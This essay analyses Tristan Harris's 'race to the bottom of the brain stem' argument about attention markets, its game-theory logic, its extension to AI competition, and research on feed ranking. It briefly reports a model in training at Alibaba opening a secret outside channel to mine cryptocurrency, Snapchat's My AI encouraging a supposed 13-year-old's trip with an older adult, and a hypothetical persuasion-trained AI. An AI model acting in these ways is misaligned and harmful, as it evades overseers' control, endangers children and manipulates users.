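# Tristan Harris's "race to the bottom of the brain stem" and its extension to AI competition

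## Harris's argument about social media

Tristan Harris is an American critic of the technology industry. He worked at Google as a design ethicist until the end of 2015 and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns to change how companies design digital products. His best-known claim is that companies competing for people's attention must appeal to ever more impulsive reactions, or they will lose users to competitors that do. He calls this competition the "race to the bottom of the brain stem." He first made the argument about apps and social media, and the documentary *The Social Dilemma* later brought it to a mass audience. Since 2023, he and his co-founder Aza Raskin have also applied it to generative AI.

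Harris's argument came out of his own working life. As a boy he practised magic, which taught him that attention has limits a performer can use. At Stanford he joined the Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B. J. Fogg taught students how software can change behaviour. He then founded Apture, which put explanatory pop-ups on publishers' websites. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, Harris (2017) described what went wrong. He wanted to help people learn, but The Economist, one of his customers, wanted readers to stay on its site for longer, and Apture had to deliver that. He had raised four million dollars and had a team of twelve, and for a long time he could not admit that the two aims had diverged. He told the students that Mark Zuckerberg faces exactly the same dilemma with far more money at stake.

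Google acquired Apture in 2011 and put Harris to work on email. Two years later he set out the core of the argument, though not its name, in *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (Harris, 2013), a slide deck for colleagues. He wrote that successful products compete by exploiting human vulnerabilities, so their makers cannot remove the exploitative parts without giving up growth. He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. He still thought Google could fix it, because the company made its money from searches, which send people to other sites, and set the notification standards for more than half of the world's mobile phones.

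The deck reached more than 5,000 employees, according to *The Binge Breaker*, The Atlantic's profile of Harris in its November 2016 issue, and Harris used it to get a job studying ethical design. Little else changed, and Chris Messina, then a designer at the company, recalled that people nodded a lot and then went back to work. Harris left to run Time Well Spent, a campaign for less distracting software, and was its only employee.

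The phrase dates from 2015 at the latest. In *Is Technology Amplifying Human Potential or Amusing Ourselves to Death*, Harris (2015) wrote that an honest competition to make useful things must turn into a race to the bottom of the brain stem. A reader's comment under a republished copy of the essay is dated 17 June 2015. *Designing responsibly in the attention economy* (Treseler, 2015), published that September, contains highlights of an interview in which Harris spoke of the phrase as a name he had used before. The Atlantic's profile of Harris introduced it to general readers a year later.

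### How the race works

Harris's argument is about the attention economy, the markets in which companies earn money, mostly from advertising, by capturing people's limited time and attention. *Stand Out of Our Light*, by Williams, another former Google employee, starts from the same observation that digital technology has made information abundant and attention scarce. Companies in these markets closely track engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. Users who stay longer see more advertisements, so companies try to keep them there with recommender systems, software that predicts which post or video a user will respond to and chooses what to show next.

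In his April 2017 TED talk, *How a Handful of Tech Companies Control Billions of Minds Every Day*, Harris used autoplay to explain the competition. YouTube wants people to watch for longer, so it plays the next video without waiting for a click. If that works, Netflix sees its share of people's time shrinking and starts the next episode automatically. Facebook is now losing time to both of them, so it plays the videos in its feed before anyone presses play.

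In another version that year, for KQED's *Tech Insiders Call Out Facebook for Literally Manipulating Your Brain*, Harris left out Netflix and gave a hypothetical example in which autoplay wins YouTube 5 percent more of people's time and Facebook loses that time. He gave no dates or internal documents for the sequence, so it should be read as a model of competitive pressure rather than a history of who copied whom.

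Nobody in the example has bad intentions. Each company makes one modest change that some of its users probably like, and Netflix and Facebook make theirs for the ordinary reason that a rival's change is drawing away their viewers. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, said on stage that the people at these companies have plenty of good intent, Harris did not dispute it and blamed the race between the companies instead.

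The brain stem regulates functions such as breathing and heartbeat, but Harris uses it as a figure of speech for impulsive reactions that come before deliberate choice. He reports no neuroscience findings to support this use. At TED he moved between the brain stem, outrage, emotion and the "lizard brain" as if they were interchangeable. In another Stanford talk, *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech*, reaching deeper down the brain stem meant creating an unconscious habit, so that people reach for the phone unprompted. In 2019 he placed the wish for other people's approval further down the brain stem than the pull of a slot machine, an order that makes fair sense as a ranking of how hard each is to resist, though not as anatomy.

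That ranking comes from Harris's 2019 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, in which he described the race as a series of stages. Companies began with features that catch and hold attention. Pulling down a screen to refresh it sometimes brings something new and sometimes nothing, and the same unpredictability keeps a gambler playing a slot machine. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, where a reader would have stopped. When those features were no longer enough, companies turned to people's sense of who they are, using likes and follower counts to get users hooked on attention from each other. This also helped the companies' business, since users who want an audience produce content for free.

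Then the competition moved to algorithms. A recommender system builds a model of each user from past clicks, likes and viewing, which Harris calls a voodoo doll, and tests videos on it to find the one that will hold the user longest. Somebody had to think of the Like button, but a system built to maximize time will learn to serve more angry posts if they keep people on the page, without anyone having the idea first. Harris had made the same point at TED, where he said that Facebook's feed would favour outrage without anyone having consciously chosen it.

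His main evidence for the power of these systems was a figure he attributed to YouTube, that recommendations drive 70 percent of its traffic. He concluded from this that algorithms had already taken control of two billion people's thoughts. The figure doesn't establish that, because it measures how people arrive at videos, and a recommender that viewers merely found useful would also produce a high share.

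### The race as a game between two companies

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to check whether Harris's reasoning is consistent. In a simple model, two companies sell advertising to the same audience. Each can either use the kind of design Harris objects to (exploit) or avoid it (hold back). The profits in the table are invented, and only their ranking matters. Company A's profit comes first in each pair.

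| | B holds back | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
| **A exploits** | 60, 35 | 45, 45 |

If B holds back, A earns 50 by holding back too and 60 by exploiting. If B exploits, A earns 35 by holding back and 45 by exploiting. Exploiting earns A 10 more whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both exploit. Each then earns 45 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had held back, because they split the same audience as before and have paid for the extra engineering.

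This is a coordination problem because each company would be better off if both held back, but neither gains by holding back alone. Harris described the problem in 2015, using the example of a website where some users regret part of the time they spend and would like help spending less. The website can't help them, because a competitor would capture the time they freed up. A promise between the two companies would not hold either, since each would gain 10 by breaking it. In this version of the game, both would benefit from an agreement that somebody could enforce, so their executives should welcome regulation.

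Now change one outcome. When both exploit, let each company earn 55 instead of 45.

Harris's own remarks suggest two possible sources for the extra money. At TED he quoted the chief executive of Netflix, who had named Facebook, YouTube and sleep as the company's biggest competitors. No company was previously earning money from the time people spent asleep or with friends. In his Senate testimony, Harris also described companies "fracking" for attention by getting people to follow three or four streams at once, which he thought might quadruple the size of the attention economy.

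With 55 in that corner of the table, each company still does better by exploiting users, whatever the other does, since 60 beats 50 and 55 beats 35. But the two now also do better when both exploit users than when both hold back, so they have no coordination problem to solve and no reason to agree to stop. Users lose, and the payoffs do not include their sleep or friendships. An agreement between the companies would not protect users, so protection has to come from outside rules.

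Harris tends to talk as if the companies were in the first game. He uses the terms "arms race" and "tragedy of the commons", which both suggest contestants who would like to stop. But his examples of sleep and split attention belong to the second game. The difference matters in practice because companies would lobby for a common rule in the first game and against it in the second.

Both versions rest on four assumptions: attention is scarce, exploitative design captures it, the company does not bear the harm, and no binding agreement exists. The first is the safest, because people have a fixed number of hours in a day, even if they can watch two screens at once.

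Whether exploitative design wins is much more open to dispute. Anderson asked Harris at TED why this wasn't simply a world with more interesting things in it than ever. Nir Eyal, who wrote a book on building habit-forming products, told The Atlantic that asking companies to give up these techniques amounts to asking them not to make their products fun, and that people eventually adapt to new media. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that the company focuses on the quality of people's experience, not the time they spend, and surveys users daily. If users notice the difference and leave for products that treat them better, the company that holds back gains the advantage, and companies compete to treat users better. Harris was partly counting on this himself. He wanted a Time Well Spent label, similar to the organic label on food, and thought that many people would pay $7 a month for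 a Facebook built around their own lives.

Harris told Anderson that even a perfect next video would only make YouTube better at keeping people at the screen, when they might also want to go to bed. This example shows that what people click on can differ from what they want. The strength of his whole argument depends on how often that happens, which the example doesn't show.

Harris told the senators that social media also harms people who never use it, because they live among voters and parents who do. These harms don't appear in a company's accounts, but lawsuits or departing advertisers could turn them into financial losses and make exploitation less profitable. A law is the obvious kind of binding agreement, but Apple and Google could impose something similar through their app stores, and Harris has repeatedly asked them to.

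### Human downgrading and the remedies of 2019

By 2019 Harris no longer treated distraction as the main problem. In that year's presentation *Humane: A New Agenda for Tech*, he argued that addiction, teenage depression, loneliness, outrage, conspiracy theories and polarization, which people usually discuss separately, have a single cause. He called these problems collectively "human downgrading" and said that the industry was downgrading people while it upgraded its machines. He also argued that everyone had been watching for technology to overtake human strengths and had missed the earlier point when it overtook human weaknesses.

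He also argues that the harms reinforce each other. He told the senators that shorter attention spans push people towards shorter messages about complicated subjects, which please half their readers and enrage the rest. The anger spreads, people trust each other less, and isolated people become more vulnerable to conspiracy theories. He called the problem existential because a society in this state can't agree on what to do about climate change or anything else.

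The statistics Harris used to support this are of mixed quality. He told the committee that each word of "moral outrage" in a tweet raises its retweet rate by 17 percent, but the Center's own paper, attached to the same testimony, reports this finding for "moral-emotional" words, a broader class. The claim that YouTube had recommended videos by the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones 15 billion times comes from a tweet by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. According to the presentation, the share of girls with serious symptoms of depression rose slowly from 17 percent in 1991 to 20 or 21 percent in 2013 and then climbed. According to the testimony, it fell for nearly two decades and then rose 170 percent between 2010 and 2017. It is hard to see how both could describe the same girls. These problems don't refute Harris's argument, but he inferred a single cause from a set of trends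 and anecdotes, and the numbers don't establish it.

Harris acknowledged in the presentation that YouTube had already cut back its recommendations of flat-earth videos, anti-vaccine conspiracies, and anorexia videos to girls who had been watching diet videos. So a company competing for attention can give up some engagement when journalists embarrass it enough. Harris argued that this works only for the problems somebody has reported, mostly in English, and that it leaves the underlying incentive unchanged. He said much the same of the screen-time tools that Apple and Google had begun putting on phones, which he called baby steps.

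Harris asked the Senate Commerce Committee to change the platforms' incentives. He wanted the law to treat platforms as fiduciaries, which, like doctors and lawyers, must act in the interest of the people they serve. Platforms present themselves as an equal party to a contract, but Harris compared them to a priest who hears two billion confessions and makes a living by selling access to the confession booth. He also wanted a different business model, because advertising ties profit to how much attention a company can extract. The Center proposed in its paper to prohibit advertising models that exploit such an intimate relationship.

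Both proposals would change the numbers in the table. A duty enforced by courts makes exploitation expensive, so it lowers the 60 and, in the second version of the game, the 55. A pact among companies would be useless in that second version. A different business model makes revenue depend less on the minutes users spend. These proposals fit Harris's argument better than his claim from the same year that only about a thousand people need to change what they are doing. If the incentives are as Harris describes them, a thousand reformed designers would still face the same choice, and he told the senators that he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed.

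Changing the business model is the weaker of the two remedies, as his own TED example shows. Netflix relied on subscriptions rather than advertising in 2017, but in his telling it still responded to YouTube with autoplay, because subscribers who stop watching eventually stop paying. A fiduciary duty would cover Netflix too, but it would require a judge to decide what is in a viewer's interest when the next episode is about to start at one in the morning. Medicine and law have had a long time to work out their answers to such questions.

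## How Harris and Raskin extended the argument to generative AI

In January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people Harris knew at AI companies began calling him. They told him that a large jump in capabilities was coming, that competition between the companies was out of control, and that governments were not ready. Harris described the calls in April 2026 on the podcast of the writer Sam Harris (no relation), in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. Tristan Harris had not previously focused on AI. Around 2015, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He left frustrated that they worried about a future runaway AI and ignored the one he thought already existed, social media. He now says he was wrong to dismiss the future risk.

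He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they heard into a talk, "The AI Dilemma". They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Singju Post has a transcript of the version from 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Three rules and two contacts

The talk begins with three rules: inventing a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate. Raskin illustrated the first rule with the right to privacy, which the American jurist Louis Brandeis had to work out almost from scratch after mass-produced cameras appeared. The other two rules generalize Harris's argument about social media.

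The third rule is too strong as a general law. Companies race in most markets, and the result is usually a cheaper or better product. Races go wrong when companies can leave other people to bear the harm. That companies can do this was one of the four assumptions behind Harris's argument about feeds, and he and Raskin need to show that it also holds for AI.

They then put social media and generative AI into a single history. They call society's encounter with the AI recommender systems that select content for social media feeds "first contact", and its encounter with generative models, which create text, code, images and speech, "second contact". Harris said that humanity lost the first encounter, although the technology was fairly simple.

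Harris and Raskin thought society had failed to prevent social media's harms because people focused on the wrong thing. Supporters said social media would give everyone a voice and help small businesses find customers, while critics complained about addiction and disinformation. Both were right, but the race for attention was producing the problems, and Raskin compared treating them one by one to whack-a-mole. In 2023, he and Harris saw the same pattern forming around AI. Enthusiasts talked about faster coding and scientific discovery, critics talked about bias and lost jobs, and hardly anyone talked about the race between the companies.

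Harris and Raskin wanted to act quickly because they argued that a society has to govern a technology before it comes to rely on it. They call this reliance entanglement, and it makes regulation harder. With social media, for example, a teenager without a Snapchat or Instagram account is socially excluded, journalists have to promote their work on Twitter, election campaigns run through the same few platforms, and the companies have become so large that removing one would hurt the whole economy. The risk of entanglement is a good reason not to wait for complete evidence, but a government that acts so early has to guess which harms will turn out to matter.

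### The race to intimacy and the race to deploy

Harris and Raskin described two races in the talk and treated them as one. Harris said that companies were racing to deploy their products because they were racing for an intimate spot in people's lives. But the two races have different prizes and do harm in different ways.

Raskin introduced the race to intimacy as the successor to the race to the bottom of the brain stem, which Harris had described in social media. In the new race, chatbot makers compete to hold the closest relationship in a user's life. Raskin said that whichever chatbot gets the primary intimate relationship wins. If he is right, this contest is harsher than the one for attention, because a user can watch both YouTube and Netflix in an evening but can have only one closest confidant. He gave no evidence that people will settle on a single chatbot.

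One of their examples was Replika, a company whose chatbots act as friends and are always available. Another was My AI, which Snapchat had recently built on ChatGPT and pinned to the top of each user's list of friends. Harris asked the audience to imagine being 13, with friends who stop replying at ten in the evening and a chatbot at the top of the list that always replies.

Their third example was a hypothetical system that Raskin called AlphaPersuade. It would learn in the same way as AlphaGo, a program that became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times. Two copies of AlphaPersuade would each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to say positive things about it. To win, a copy would have to work out its opponent's goals and how to persuade it. Raskin said that this was entirely possible with existing technology and that the result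 would be more persuasive than any known human. He expected companies to use it, along with an "AlphaFlirt", in the race to intimacy.

In the race to deploy, companies compete for market position by releasing AI products quickly, at the expense of testing them. Harris pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years and Facebook four and a half, and that Microsoft was already building the technology into the Windows 11 taskbar. Capability is a separate motive, because businesses and armies want the stronger system whether or not anybody feels attached to it. Harris called AI "an arms race to strengthen every other arms race", since it helps people develop weapons and much else.

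Harris and Raskin argue that speed is especially dangerous because developers do not know what their models can do, so a company that releases one is testing it on the public. Raskin described a model that had learned to answer questions only in English but could also answer them in Persian once it was large enough. Harris added that people discovered ChatGPT's research-grade knowledge of chemistry only after more than 100 million users had access to the model.

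Midway through the talk, Harris said that second-contact AI is "not even optimizing for anything particularly". This remark separates the two races more clearly than anything else in the talk. On his theory, a feed does harm because of what it maximizes. The harms he now listed came from capabilities that anyone could pick up, such as finding and exploiting security holes, or cloning a voice from three seconds of audio so that a swindler can call a mother and pose as her child. The company that made the model earns nothing from that call. It caused the harm by releasing the model too soon, not by exploiting anyone's instincts. Evidence about whether feeds exploit their users is therefore relevant to the race to intimacy but hardly at all to the race to deploy.

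Raskin's test of My AI shows how easily the two are confused. Posing as a 13-year-old, he told the chatbot about a romantic trip out of state with someone 18 years older. The chatbot said the trip sounded like a lot of fun, and when he asked how to make a first sexual experience special, it suggested candles or music. Snapchat was taking part in the race to intimacy when it pinned the chatbot above a child's friends to win a place in the child's life. But Snapchat had nothing to gain from that answer, and more testing would probably have caught it.

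### The remedy of 2023

Harris said he had asked all the leading AI safety people he knew what would help most, and that their answer was to slow the public deployment of large language models. He insisted he did not want to stop research or prevent anyone from building AI. He compared releasing models to the public to testing nuclear weapons above ground, which governments had agreed to stop.

He also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. He thought AI developers should have to show that a system is safe, just as makers of drugs and aircraft have to test them before the public uses them. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the podcast episode that carried the talk, misstates this in its summary, which calls for the makers of AI to prove that it is dangerous. Raskin relayed two other proposals, that developers should have to know who their customers are before giving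 them access to a new model, and that they should be liable for what a model did, even if somebody had leaked it.

Harris and Raskin gave several answers to the objection that the United States would lose to China if it slowed AI releases. Harris argued that unregulated deployment would also make the country lose, because a democracy stops working when its citizens can no longer agree on anything. He said the Chinese government considered these models unsafe and was not releasing them to its own population. Raskin said that China advanced by following American work closely, so slower releases in the United States would slow China too. He gave the example of a Facebook model that leaked onto the internet within days of its release to researchers. Harris added that export controls were already holding China back and that American laboratories could continue their research as fast as they liked.

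Raskin's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. The model itself leaked, and anybody could then copy it and build on it. Keeping a chatbot out of Snapchat would not have prevented that. The point about Chinese caution did not last either, and by 2026 Harris was naming the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek among the racers. His last answer was the best, since a country that slows only its product launches gives up little of its technical lead, but it works only as long as nobody is asking the laboratories to slow down.

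### From slower releases to slower development

Harris repeated the argument a few weeks later in a television interview with the journalist Lester Holt, excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Video Link*. He called the launch of ChatGPT a starting gun, after which every other company felt it had to deploy or lose to Microsoft. He said that the race to deploy "becomes the race to recklessness", because companies cannot release AI that quickly and also get it right.

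By 2026 he explained almost everything about AI this way. He told Sam Harris that the arms race was "the only story that matters", and that it lay behind mass joblessness, teenage suicides involving chatbots, and companies' use of other people's intellectual property. The race to intimacy became a race for attachment, in which companies try to make people depend on an AI for the security they would otherwise get from another person. In an interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson the same month, also transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he still described social media companies going "lower on the brainstem" and used autoplay as his example. He said the same pressure applied even to Anthropic, an AI company founded with an emphasis on safety, because it would lose users, investors and its say in government policy if it released weaker models than its rivals or released them later.

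His account of how AI companies would make money had changed more. In 2023 he had attributed the race to intimacy to a business model based on engagement. In the conversation with Sam Harris he said that neither subscriptions nor advertising could repay what the companies had borrowed and raised, and that only taking over the world's paid work, a market he put at $50 trillion, would do it. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) had already reported his warning about where that would lead if unchecked. The new account strengthens his argument about the race to deploy but gives less support to his argument about the race to intimacy. A lonely user's attachment is worth much less to a company that plans to replace workers than to one that sells advertising, unless it also brings in data or impresses investors.

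The argument now also gave countries a much larger role. Harris argued that the United States had won the race to build social media and then harmed itself with it, so being first was worth little to a country that governed the technology badly. He said "AI will win" a race between the United States and China to build something neither can control.

In 2023 Harris and Raskin said that AI makes stronger AI, and they opened with a survey of researchers about human extinction, but they expressly set aside the scenario in which an AI improves itself beyond human control. Three years later Harris wanted governments to outlaw closed-loop self-improvement, in which an AI runs experiments and rewrites itself with no human involved, and to imprison people who break the ban. He pointed to a recent incident at the Chinese company Alibaba. He said that a model still in training had opened a secret channel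 to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency, and that the company's security staff had found out by accident.

If the danger lies there, slowing public releases will not address it, because the model had not been released to anyone. Harris now asked for international limits on development. He cited precedents for cooperation between rivals, including a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. He also cited the Indus Waters Treaty, which he said India and Pakistan had concluded during a shooting war, though they signed it in 1960, between wars.

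In September 2026, people inside the AI industry called for slower development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) carried an interview that Harris recorded after the resignation, whose title reused his phrase "race to recklessness". Anthropic's chief executive then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks worse. In April, Harris had used Anthropic as an example of why even a careful developer has to keep up with its competitors.

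Harris told the National News Desk that 1,300 employees of the top laboratories had signed a letter saying "we need to slow down frontier development", according to *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026). The statement that best fits his description is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), but its 1,171 signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option of slowing down.

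This new demand means Harris can no longer give his best answer on China, which was that American research would continue at full speed. That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the US Treasury's position that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Harris now replies that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in control, so both governments have a selfish reason to avoid building something that neither could control. How persuasive this is depends on how likely a loss of control seems, since an official who expects to keep control of the technology will see a pause only as giving up a lead.

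Harris made much the same point to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October. He said the race changes once people fear "all of us losing" more than they fear "me losing to you". Suppose that a lead is worth *g* to the country that gains it, that racing brings a probability *p* of losing control of AI, and that this would cost every country *L*. If *p* × *L* is greater than *g*, each country does best to hold back as long as the other does. But if the rival is already racing, the danger exists anyway, and a country that holds back may reduce it only slightly while giving up the lead. Fear can therefore keep an agreement in place, but each side still needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

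Harris doubts that the people running the companies feel enough of this fear. He told Sam Harris that nuclear war is clearly the worst outcome for both sides, but someone who believes that superintelligent AI is inevitable may prefer a catastrophe caused by his own company to one caused by a rival. He was guessing at their psychology, partly from a remark by Elon Musk about preferring to be around to see it. The guess explains why he looks for outside pressure. In September he said that the public and Congress could push men who hate losing to each other to cooperate, and that other countries could do the same to the United States and China, according to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026).

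Even willing governments would find the new demand harder to enforce than the old one. Anyone can see when Snapchat adds a chatbot, but a company can train a model or automate its research without outsiders knowing. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow such work deliberately.

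## Does competition for attention do what Harris says?

Harris drew many of his critics with *The Social Dilemma*, a Jeff Orlowski film that Netflix released in September 2020. Some think he exaggerates what social media can do to people, while others agree that much of the harm is real but dispute his explanation of it.

### The case against the film

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes the most damaging charge. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats exaggerated claims about a technology's power. Social media companies tell advertisers that they can predict and steer what people do, and Vinsel thinks critics like Harris repeat this claim as a warning without checking whether it is true. Harris's statement that algorithms had taken control of two billion people's thoughts fits this description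 well.

The best reply is that the race needs only a small influence over people, not mind control. Netflix has a reason to copy YouTube's autoplay if the feature wins YouTube a few percent of people's time, and a company can measure a gain of that size by testing the feature on its own users. But a weaker influence probably does less harm, so anyone who relies on this reply needs separate evidence before blaming the race for polarization or the collapse of shared truth.

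The economist Kevin Murphy appears briefly in the film, on a panel with Harris. A Hoover Institution review criticises the film for including no other sceptic and for never introducing him. Murphy objects that newspapers and television also played on people's addictions, and that social media is just the next thing. The film's answer is that computing power has grown about a trillionfold since the 1960s while human brains have stayed the same, but that growth doesn't show that technology has become more persuasive. A better answer would have been that a newspaper printed the same front page for everybody, whereas a recommender system assembles a different one for each reader and measures within seconds whether it worked.

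Murphy's history also partly supports Harris. If newspapers turned to sensation because they were competing for readers, competition for attention does have the effect Harris describes, and had it long before smartphones. But the history undermines his suggestion that people can't adapt this time.

In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, Zachary Loeb questions the credibility of the repentant insiders. He argues that either they failed to see what they were building, and so have poor judgement, or they saw it and carried on, and so are lying now. His favourite example is Harris's remark in the film that no one got upset when bicycles showed up. People did get upset about bicycles, as anyone who had read some history of technology would know. The Hoover Institution's reviewer, who defends free markets and otherwise has little in common with Loeb, picked out the same remark.

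Harris's former job at Google doesn't make his argument about incentives wrong, and he warned his colleagues in writing while he still worked there. Insiders can also supply evidence that nobody else has. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, gave key testimony in the states' case against the company this August. Harris's mistake about the bicycle still matters, because he says social media differs from every earlier technology, and he can't know that without knowing how people received the earlier ones.

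The writer and activist Cory Doctorow doubts the companies' powers of persuasion as much as Vinsel does. His rival explanation for their bad behaviour is monopoly, which he sets out in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a reply mainly to Shoshana Zuboff, another of the film's interviewees. He argues that the big platforms can treat people badly because they bought up the companies that users might have left for, and because leaving means losing touch with friends. He wants governments to break the companies up and make them interoperable, so that someone could quit Facebook and still exchange messages with people who stay.

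A defender of Harris can reply that the giants do compete with each other. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's claim that Meta holds a monopoly, largely because Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. But the ruling doesn't settle whether that competition helps or hurts users. Harris's argument implies that another rival makes every product more exploitative, while Doctorow expects another rival to give users a way to leave.

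### Do more rivals make products more addictive?

Each of them can be right, depending on how scarce attention is. The economists Ichihashi and Kim (2022) showed this in *Addictive Platforms*, using a model in which platforms are free to use and earn more when they get more attention. Each platform chooses its level of addictiveness, *d*. A consumer sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides her attention among them, up to a maximum of *A*. The attention she gives them leaves less for other activities.

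The model's results follow from its definition of "addictive". Raising a platform's addictiveness, *d*, lowers the total benefit *u*(*a*, *d*) that the consumer gets from giving it an amount of attention *a*, but increases the benefit of giving it a little more. Consumers therefore gain less from joining a more addictive platform, but find it harder to stop using once they have joined.

A platform with rivals has a reason to raise *d*, because that takes attention from them. It also has a reason to lower *d*, because a consumer who can use other platforms can more easily refuse to join this one. The table shows the paper's example, in which *u* = 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)) and each unit of attention costs 0.5, for two values of *A*. The units are arbitrary.

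| Maximum attention (*A*) | Platforms | Addictiveness (*d*) | Consumer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the consumer has an attention budget of only 0.5, a single platform gets all of it without being addictive at all, so it has nothing to gain from raising its addictiveness, *d*. If a second platform enters, each can take attention from the other, which is the race Harris describes. Both become somewhat addictive, and the consumer is worse off than she was with a monopoly.

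When she has 1.0 of attention to give, a single platform can go after attention she would otherwise have kept for herself. It raises *d* until she would be just as happy not joining. A second platform gives her an alternative, so both have to keep *d* lower, as Doctorow would expect.

Only some of Harris's examples depend on competition between companies. In his TED story, autoplay wins time from rivals such as Netflix and Facebook. But he also says that companies compete with sleep and friendship, and that they get people to follow several streams at once. A monopolist would want that attention too. The more social media has grown by taking time from the rest of life, the less of the damage he can attribute to competition.

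Ichihashi and Kim's results also bear on whether the companies would welcome a common rule. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competing platforms add so many that all would earn more under a shared cap. This is a coordination problem of the kind Harris describes. If the features are cheap and attention is plentiful, platforms acting together would choose at least as much addictiveness as they do when competing, so an agreement could leave users worse off.

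The model gives some support to Harris's wish for a different business model, since platforms set *d* at zero when they earn money only from a flat price. That result assumes that what people pay doesn't depend on how long they watch, which isn't quite true of Netflix.

Two of the model's assumptions matter most. The first is that consumers know how addictive a platform is before they join, and can stay away. An 11-year-old opening an Instagram account probably doesn't know, which would remove much of the restraint that competition provides. The second is that addictive features make the service worse. If a feature both attracts people and holds them, competition improves the service however scarce attention is, which is roughly what Nir Eyal argued when he defended making products fun. Whether users are actually worse off is therefore an empirical question.

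### A trap among users

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to find out by measuring how much students value TikTok and Instagram. In online experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges, they first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everybody else kept using theirs. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47, and about nine in ten users put a positive value on the product.

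They then asked students to suppose that all the participating students at their university, themselves included, had to deactivate together, and whether they would want to be paid for that or would pay to make it happen. TikTok users were now willing to pay $24 on average, and Instagram users $6. By their own valuations, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have been better off if the product had not existed. *Product market traps in social media*, a summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), puts the average for TikTok at $43 when students who didn't use it are included.

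The gap between being paid $55 and paying $24 is $79, which measures how much a student minds being the one left out. When the researchers asked people why they kept using something they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. To test whether students simply disliked technology companies or liked the idea of everyone getting off their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps and found that students wanted to keep them.

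This is good evidence against the argument that people must benefit from a product because they choose to use it. But the participants were college students, who live unusually close to one another, and the large deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Participants put the chance of that at about 45 percent for Instagram.

This trap also differs from Harris's. In his, companies would like to stop exploiting people, but none can stop alone without falling behind. Here the users are stuck, because each would like everybody to leave but doesn't want to leave alone. This can happen with a single platform and no race. A monopolist even has a reason to make it worse, since a company can raise demand by making life less pleasant for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention one example, the green bubbles that mark messages from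 people without an iPhone. Harris noticed this trap when he talked about teenagers whose friends exclude them for not being on Snapchat, but he attributed it to the race. Neither breaking up Meta nor persuading its rivals to behave better would free those teenagers.

### What ranking by engagement does

Harris's other causal claim is that a recommender system built to maximize time spent will learn to serve outrage. On Twitter, at least, he was largely right. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in February 2023 and compared the posts in their ranked feeds with those they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the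 chronological feed.

The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see these posts. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, but they did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. This shows a gap between what people click on and what they want, which Harris could illustrate only with a story about bedtime. The gap is modest, and half the political posts were angry even before the algorithm ranked them.

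It is harder to show whether angrier feeds change people. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. They switched a random share of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users who were switched spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Harris's claim that ranking holds attention. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party hardly changed.

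Meta often quoted this result, but it is weaker than it looks. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to Science that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ranked feed in the comparison wasn't the usual one. The experiment also tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed they have had for years.

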